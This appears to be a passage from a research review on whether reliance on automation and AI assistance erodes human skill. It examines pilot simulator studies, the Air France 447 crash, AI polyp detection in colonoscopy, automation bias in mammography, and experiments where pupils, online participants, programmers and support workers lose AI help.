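The researchers then introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. When one altimeter lagged, 12 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although the flight director conflicted with it and the other altimeters were correct. Five never checked those altimeters. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots triggered the warning four to 13 times.

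Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, except during instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer navigates, and lose them by daydreaming. The correlations could equally mean that some people are less attentive in everything they do.

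The study had only 16 volunteers and no record of how well they had once navigated, so it cannot show how much skill anyone lost. Deskilling is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because all of these pilots had trained in a method that the computer later took over. The split also fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones, which is a concern for anyone who relies on an AI advisor.

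### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took nearly two years to recover the flight recorders. The 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the last few minutes of the flight almost second by second.

The captain left the cockpit for a rest at about 2:00 Greenwich time, leaving two copilots in charge. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. At 2:10:05, with the aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet, its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without stall protection.

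An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover by lowering the nose.

The crew had little to do at this point, because in its backup mode the A330 roughly holds its altitude by itself and needs only gentle corrections to keep the wings level. But the flying pilot made large movements to control the roll and also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The other copilot said that they had lost the speed readings and began reading out warning messages. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing.

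The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. At 2:10:51 it came on again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot at the controls applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. Neither man mentioned the warning. The airspeed readings on both sides were correct again about a minute after the failure. By then the aircraft was near the top of its climb, at about 38,000 feet, and it soon began to fall.

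When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. The stall warning then stopped, although the stall had worsened. The warning depends on the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and the computers reject that measurement when the measured speed is below 60 knots. So when the flying pilot pushed the nose down, the measurement became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which stopped the warning. None of the three pilots identified the stall before the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

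### Lost skill, missing training or confusing displays

Some evidence suggests that the pilots had lost skill. The flying pilot had made one landing in the previous 30 days, and the other copilot had made two. An internal Air France safety report, quoted by the BEA, had found that the handling skills of long-haul pilots and of those trained from scratch were sometimes poor. This evidence agrees with the simulator studies, but nobody had measured how well these two men flew at their best, so there is no baseline for judging their flying in the accident.

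The evidence for missing training is stronger. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much narrower. They could not have learned it on the job either, because the autopilot flies the cruise, so this was a case of never-skilling. They had practised stalls in the simulator, but at around 10,000 feet and expecting the warning. A few months before the accident they had also practised losing their airspeed readings, but that exercise did not include the burst of messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic.

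Both copilots had learned to recognise a stall, however, and it is quite plausible that this skill had decayed. The BEA points out that the safety rules assumed the ability would last a whole career, even though a pilot may meet an approaching stall only a few times after basic training.

The displays made the crew's task harder. They showed no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The flight director's bars disappeared and then came back in a different mode, indicating a climb, and the BEA thinks the flying pilot probably followed them. If so, he showed automation bias by trusting the flight director's wrong guidance over a correct alarm. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but neither copilot called for the procedure.

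The captain's simulator training had included a stall at 33,000 feet on another Airbus, for which he qualified in 1990, and a 1997 session on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude flight. Yet he did not recognise the stall either. What he learned may have faded, or perhaps no one could have understood the situation after arriving halfway through, with a warning that kept starting and stopping.

Crews who had lost their airspeed readings before this accident also tended to doubt the stall warning and skip the procedure, but they stayed close to their flight path and landed safely. On balance, missing training and confusing displays explain more of this accident than lost skill does. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation makes pilots forget how to fly, although it is often cited as proof.

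### Getting pilots to practise

The BEA recommended that Europe's regulator require regular exercises in manually handling an approaching stall and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. It also asked European and US regulators to consider a display of the angle at which air meets the wing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert in 2013 that encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in training and ordinary flights. The FAA cites a European bulletin from the same year, which warned that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skills. A second FAA alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017), listed training topics such as managing the aircraft's energy and the differences between high and low altitude. According to Werfelman (2017), crews were to weigh the risks and choose suitable moments to fly by hand.

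A 2022 draft circular from the FAA grouped hand-flying with monitoring and managing the automation, and noted that existing rules already required training in all of them. The agency only encouraged practice on ordinary flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*.

Pilots have good reason to be careful about practising manual flying with passengers on board. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no cue to descend. When they noticed, they switched the flight director off and continued using only the basic instrument readings. The pilot at the controls let the speed fall too far, and the tail struck the runway. The investigators judged his manual flying inadequate, so he did need practice.

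Simulators avoid this danger, but the pilots usually know roughly what is coming. The BEA argued that the rehearsed scenarios of the time did not prepare crews for the shock of a real failure. Casner and colleagues' surprise faults are probably both a better test and better practice than a familiar exercise.

Incident reports were more useful for finding equipment problems than for finding pilots' errors. Air France, Airbus and the regulators had shared a lot of information about iced-up speed probes, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before Flight 447 crashed. But crews' reports were often vague, and the reporting system did not detect that pilots were repeatedly failing to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings.

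Inspectors missed problems too. French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated some 350,000 flights. Crews knew what the inspectors expected and generally managed to provide it. The inspectors had made no specific comments to Air France after their in-flight checks, while the airline's own review found poor handling skills.

The effect of the American alerts is harder to judge. The FAA drew up a survey for 324 respondents to find out what operators had done about the 2017 alert, which suggests that the agency doesn't routinely track how much pilots fly by hand.

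### The safety record

Flying became far safer during the decades in which cockpits became automated, which is the obvious objection to worrying about pilots' loss of skill. Even if pilots lost some skill, passengers seem to be much better off overall.

The safety record is a strong argument for autopilots but weaker evidence that pilots kept their skills, because accident rates measure how pilots perform with automation. Their unassisted performance could decline for years with little effect on the record, as long as the automation rarely failed. Engines, weather radar, ground-proximity warnings and training also improved over the same period, so automation doesn't account for all of the safety gains. Still, a slightly out-of-practice pilot with a good autopilot may well be safer than a well-practiced one without it. The studies here suggest that pilots need more practice, especially in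 navigating and diagnosing faults, and none suggests removing the autopilot.

An AI advisor may not bring the same trade-off to a farm or a rural clinic as the autopilot brings to a cockpit. An airline pilot has a second pilot in the next seat, written procedures for many failures, and a simulator where mistakes harm no one. An examiner checks the pilot's skills every year. A smallholder usually has none of this, and practising without the advisor means risking part of the harvest. A nurse in a rural clinic has had formal training and may have to renew a licence, but often works alone, with no colleague to question a bad recommendation and no chance to practise handling the system's errors.

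After Air France 447 crashed, the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, recovered the flight recorders from 3,900 metres down and published what it learned for every other airline to use. When a crop fails because of bad AI advice, there is usually no recording of what the farmer saw and did, and nobody whose job is to warn other farmers.

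## Colonoscopy doctors and AI that points out polyps

Colonoscopy clinics record what the doctor found at each examination, a kind of record that farmers lack. Researchers can use these records to check whether doctors who have worked with AI find less without it. The software is also closer to an AI advisor than an autopilot is, because it points out possible polyps on a screen and leaves the decision to the doctor.

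### What the doctors look for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they are not removed.

The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\text{colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma}}{\text{all colonoscopies}}$$

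Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy, as Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. But the ADR is a crude measure, because a doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as a doctor who finds all four. The rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

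*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, and 9% of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer. They miss some because a bend or fold keeps them off the screen, and others because they don't recognise them when they appear.

Detection software can help only with the second kind of miss. A neural network trained to recognise the shape and structure of polyps analyses the camera's live video and draws a green box around anything suspicious. The doctor then looks more closely and decides whether it is a polyp. Many boxes are false alarms.

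*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. But Dominitz and colleagues write that real-world studies have generally failed to show a benefit. Zhou's hospital, at Stanford, tried the software for three months, found no significant difference (40.1% with it, 41.8% without) and stopped using it.

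### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors detected polyps without AI after four Polish centres began using the software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so their doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, while the doctors were getting used to it.

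The 19 endoscopists were anything but beginners. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate. If AI caused the whole fall, then for about one patient in 17, the doctors would have found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one.

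How certain is the fall? The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.284 \times 0.716}{795} + \frac{0.224 \times 0.776}{648}} \approx 0.023$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, either side of the estimate, so the data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points. A fall of 1.6 points would be a minor concern, but a fall of 10.5 points would mean that doctors had lost more than a third of their detection rate.

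This calculation treats the patients as independent, although they shared 19 doctors. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between the doctors and for the patients' age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still lower, at 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The drop differed greatly between men and women, though. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Among the five women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why a green box should affect women more, and the difference may be due to a few individuals or to the centres where they worked.

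Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, took this as a sign that the best performers have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues raise another possible explanation, regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

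### What else changed that winter

After AI was introduced, the share of patients who were men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection, but the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, so it missed any age differences within those groups. The reason for the examination was also missing from the doctors' records in more than a third of cases.

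A change in Polish health policy made this worse. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than patients seen promptly. Nobody knows whether they were, but such a difference would produce this kind of fall.

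Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain the ADR for colonoscopies with AI on. Software that raises detection in trials should have made up for much of a doctor's lapse, yet the ADR with AI on was still lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Across all colonoscopies after AI arrived, with or without it, the ADR was 24%. A change in patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. So would careless inspection, because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never passes over.

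Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who used it also did the comparison colonoscopies without it and may have become worse at working unaided. This would matter a great deal if true, but as Zhou points out, supporting it would require checking which trials used doctors who had already been exposed to AI.

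The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spent inspecting the lining as they pulled the tube back. This is a serious gap because the data would have shown whether doctors had sped up. If they had, researchers could have asked whether the software or the longer list of patients was responsible.

Another objection is that the secondary outcomes did not clearly fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes as hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This objection seems weaker than the others. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, nearly the same as the relative drop in the ADR. It missed statistical significance only because the count varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas held steady (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but they were so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall or a rise of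 nearly half. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Large growths are also easier to see, so a less attentive doctor would miss the small ones first. The steady count of advanced adenomas is therefore somewhat reassuring for patients, but it doesn't show that the doctors were searching as well as before.

Budzyń and colleagues defend the three-month window on the grounds that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons other than AI. But by the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp, particularly as they still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI. They had kept up far more practice than long-haul pilots, who rarely land, or the Boeing pilots, who had stopped navigating by radio beacon altogether. If AI did cause the fall, it probably changed how the doctors paid attention,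 and "deskilling" in the strict sense may be the wrong word for it.

In a reply to published letters, three of the study's authors described it as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. That description is about right, and more modest than much of the discussion that followed.

### Three studies that point the other way

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of a single centre that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. They followed its endoscopists for three years and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also kept a running tally of results for each group of doctors to see whether detection was rising or falling. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25% improved, and the others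 stayed about the same.

Three years is long enough for a real loss of skill to appear, so this study is a useful counterweight to the three months studied in Poland. But doctors could also have improved over that time for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a more worrying possibility from the same data, that the boxes distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it, and severely abnormal adenomas made up 4.6% and 3.0% respectively.

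The counts in Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* make this less alarming. They match the percentages only if the percentages are shares of all the growths found. The AI group had many more small growths, which lowered the share that were serious. Since the groups had equal numbers of patients, the raw counts are a fairer comparison. Doctors found 72 severely abnormal adenomas with AI and 79 without, which is almost no difference. They still found far fewer cancers with AI, 16 compared with 31. But the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and doctors are unlikely to have overlooked many growths of that size because of a green box. Okumura's explanation, that the patients differed in some way the matching did not capture, is more likely.

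The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper withdrawal test. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

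| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations. The three with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the gain almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors.

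The study does not rule out a loss of several percentage points among the experienced doctors. The interval around their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and at the low end their rate would have fallen from about 28% to 23%. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. Their average colonoscopy in the last phase took place 17 months later than in the first, and ordinary progress over that time could have hidden some harm.

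The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it, and report that the system's sound signal annoyed some endoscopists. If the doctors mostly ignored the software, they had little chance to become dependent on it. In that case, the study is good evidence that having the tool available does no harm, but weaker evidence about the effects of relying on it.

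Never-skilling is a separate worry. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a 2025 review, warns that trainees who rely on the software may never learn to recognise subtle changes in the lining themselves. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three new endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, all at one Polish centre. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did after training, all without AI. The AI-trained doctors had an ADR of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others, and found flat, easily missed growths called sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%.

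They also seem to have spent about a minute longer on the inspection, although the withdrawal time was missing for 38% of cases. Orzeszko and colleagues think the false alarms may have helped, because a trainee who has to check every box, including the wrong ones, gets a lot of practice in looking closely.

It is an appealing explanation, but the study compares three people with three people. The reported interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, reflects the 6,000 patients and takes no account of how much trainees differ from one another. They differ a lot. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Suppose that the standard deviation between trainees is 6 points, which is modest for such a range. The difference between two randomly chosen groups of three would then have a standard deviation of

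$$6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

A gap of five points could therefore easily come from who happened to be in each group. Nobody had measured the six doctors' ability during training, and they had several different mentors. The study makes it less likely that AI training is disastrous, since all six reached the minimum standard of 25%.

### Could all of these results be right?

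Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 among the experienced Norwegian doctors, but both figures are uncertain. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time.

The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian study ignored polyps under 5 mm, which may well be the first ones a doctor misses when attention slips. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may cause a lapse that goes away after doctors stop using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so he is well placed to compare them.

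A change in how doctors look at the screen could cause a lapse like that. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. They interpret this as doctors waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. If the habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would miss polyps they were able to recognise, and would probably start searching again after working without the boxes for a while. But the experiment recorded eye movements with AI on. Whether gaze explains the Polish result is still uncertain, according to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review.

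Reduced effort is a related explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. But the Polish doctors could see whether the software was running, so they had no reason to expect help on the days without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more generously in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. They argue that doctors may sensibly shift their attention from spotting polyps to other tasks, such as exposing more of the lining, and that this becomes dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software is off or wrong. The Polish data give this little support,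 because doctors who had become better at exposing the lining should have done well with AI on, and the doctors in the study did not.

The best explanation is probably that doctors' attention lapsed modestly and temporarily, and that a change in patients made the lapse look larger. The evidence for the lapse is thin. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it.

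### When the AI is wrong

Another danger is that people follow bad advice, which an experiment can test much more quickly than loss of skill. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

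Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the computer's suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%. These results show automation bias, which was weaker among the very experienced, but they don't show that the radiologists had lost any skill.

Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, cite later colonoscopy studies in which endoscopists sometimes accepted wrong AI suggestions and sometimes rejected correct ones. According to Levartovsky and Kopylov, the eye-tracking experiment also found that doctors mistook normal lining for a polyp more often when using AI.

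A doctor can check a box that the software draws in error, but a missed polyp produces no box, and a doctor who has come to rely on the boxes may assume that the lining is clear. The mammography experiment did not test the effect of a missing suggestion, because the radiologists always received one. An assistant that comments only after the clinician has decided would make it harder to skip the search.

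Evidence that doctors defer to AI is still much easier to find than evidence that they lose skill by relying on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### What professional bodies recommend

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its training curriculum, by Mori and colleagues, in December 2025. Its six recommendations are expert opinion, because the drafters found no prospective studies on which to base them, and each won the support of at least 90% of those who voted. Endoscopists should:

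- be competent in ordinary endoscopy
- understand the basic concepts behind AI
- have practical training with approved systems
- know about automation bias and the opposite tendency to dismiss AI after seeing it make a mistake
- avoid relying on AI alone for decisions
- monitor quality measures such as the ADR before, during and after its introduction.

The society adds that clinics may consider removing the software if it has unwanted effects. It takes no position on whether trainees should use AI from the start or learn the basics first, though its first recommendation seems to favour the basics. This decision probably matters most for never-skilling. The six new endoscopists in Poland provide a little evidence that starting with AI does no harm.

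The American Gastroenterological Association's draft guideline suggested using the software, but the association changed this to no recommendation after many public comments, Siddique told UCSF CODEX. Zhou says the reason was very low certainty about whether the software prevents cancer or deaths.

Several doctors want to go further than the European curriculum and schedule regular practice with AI off. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose this for trainees, and Siddique suggests that experienced doctors may need it too. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, which requires turning the software off for some procedures.

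Even if a clinic set aside days for unassisted work, it would need a long time to notice that an individual doctor was slipping. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies by that doctor before AI arrived and another 820 after. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole study. A clinic can get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but then it won't know which of them needs the practice.

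## Experiments that give people AI help and then take it away

Detection fell after the Polish clinics introduced AI, but so much else changed that winter that the cause is uncertain. A withdrawal test can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets the AI. But the tasks in these experiments are short and most participants are still learning them, so the experiments are better at showing never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, than the loss of a skill people already had.

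### School maths with two kinds of chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on a set of problems and sat a closed-book exam with very similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

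The school had already placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control group had notes and a textbook. The second group also had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutor built on the same model and supplied with the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

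These average marks out of 100 are based on figures in an early version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each AI group's mark is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, who had practised with a textbook. The difference was 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 1 mark to 10. The guided tutor had no measurable effect on exam marks.

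The pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The plain chatbot could have harmed pupils in two ways. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", so it might have taught them wrong methods (mis-skilling). Or it might have solved the practice problems for them. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because exam marks were not clearly lower on the topics where the chatbot's reasoning had been wrong.

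Their analysis leaves more doubt than that suggests. It implies that a chatbot that never made mistakes would have lowered pupils' scores by 3.5 marks, but the interval around this estimate includes zero. Comparing the two chatbots doesn't settle the matter, because the tutor differed from the plain version both in having the right solutions and in withholding them.

### Ten minutes of correct answers

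*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. The assistant ran on GPT-5 and was given the correct solution to every fraction problem, so wrong answers can't explain a loss in those two experiments. Participants worked for about ten minutes with or without the assistant. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone.

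| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7%* |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*The difference in skipping is not statistically significant.

The first experiment had lopsided groups because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could qualify without knowing any fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone on easy problems before introducing the AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap is more trustworthy, and is equivalent to about one person in six solving one fewer problem.

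Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. Some of the gap must come from missed practice, since the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems unaided. Liu and colleagues also blame a loss of persistence, because people who had used AI gave up more often. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out that they can. The experiments did not test either idea.

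In each experiment, the extra skipped problems amount to about half of the shortfall in solved ones (9 points out of 17, 3 out of 6, and 7 out of 13). Skipping therefore explains at most about half of the loss, even if people would have solved all of those extra problems had they tried. But low effort can also produce wrong answers, and pay did not depend on the score. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had also told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty.

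After the second experiment, participants said how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% solved by the control group, which also had no AI help. The people who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems beforehand. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested from the start, so their lower score is not strong evidence that asking for answers does the harm.

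### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people, mostly freelance or professional software developers. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

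The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference in the paper itself is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. By either figure, the developers with AI scored about a quarter lower than those without it, a larger loss than the Turkish pupils' 17%, which was also measured relative to the control group. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

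The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors of their own (typically three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to work out what had gone wrong. This is a problem if people are expected to supervise AI-written code, because debugging is the skill they would need most.

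Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
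| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers who had no AI. But this compares the more careful half of the developers with AI to all of those without it, including the careless ones. The more careful half of the developers without AI might have scored well above 69%, so the result doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning completely. The group with the highest score also had only two people.

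People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better, which argues against retyping as a simple remedy. Time spent on a task seems to matter less than what someone is thinking about while doing it.

Participants in online experiments may use AI even when they are assigned to work without it. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin changed to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, but some may have ignored the request.

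### Customer-service workers when the software failed

All three experiments found a loss after a short time. The best-known workplace evidence suggests the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. During text chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved about 30% more.

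Unplanned outages sometimes left workers without the assistant for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, they still finished chats faster than they had before the firm introduced AI, although dependence on the assistant should have slowed them down. The gain grew with exposure, from almost none after one month of use to a clear one after three months.

The improvement appeared only in workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month. Those who had often ignored them showed none, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the first group learned by trying replies they would not have written themselves, such as ones with a more sympathetic opening, and seeing how customers responded.

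The estimates are noisy. Taken at face value, chats were 15% to 25% shorter when the assistant failed and 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. People are unlikely to work faster without help, so the chats during failures were probably different, perhaps easier. Workers who followed the suggestions closely may also have been quicker learners to begin with.

A larger problem is that the study measured only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the customer's problem. Speed is a poor measure of lost skill because accuracy usually fades more. The workers also never stopped practising, because even on a normal day the assistant offered no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats.

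Still, these people did the job for a living and had used the tool for months, which was not true of the participants in any of the laboratory experiments. The result makes it unlikely that AI help always leaves people worse at their work.

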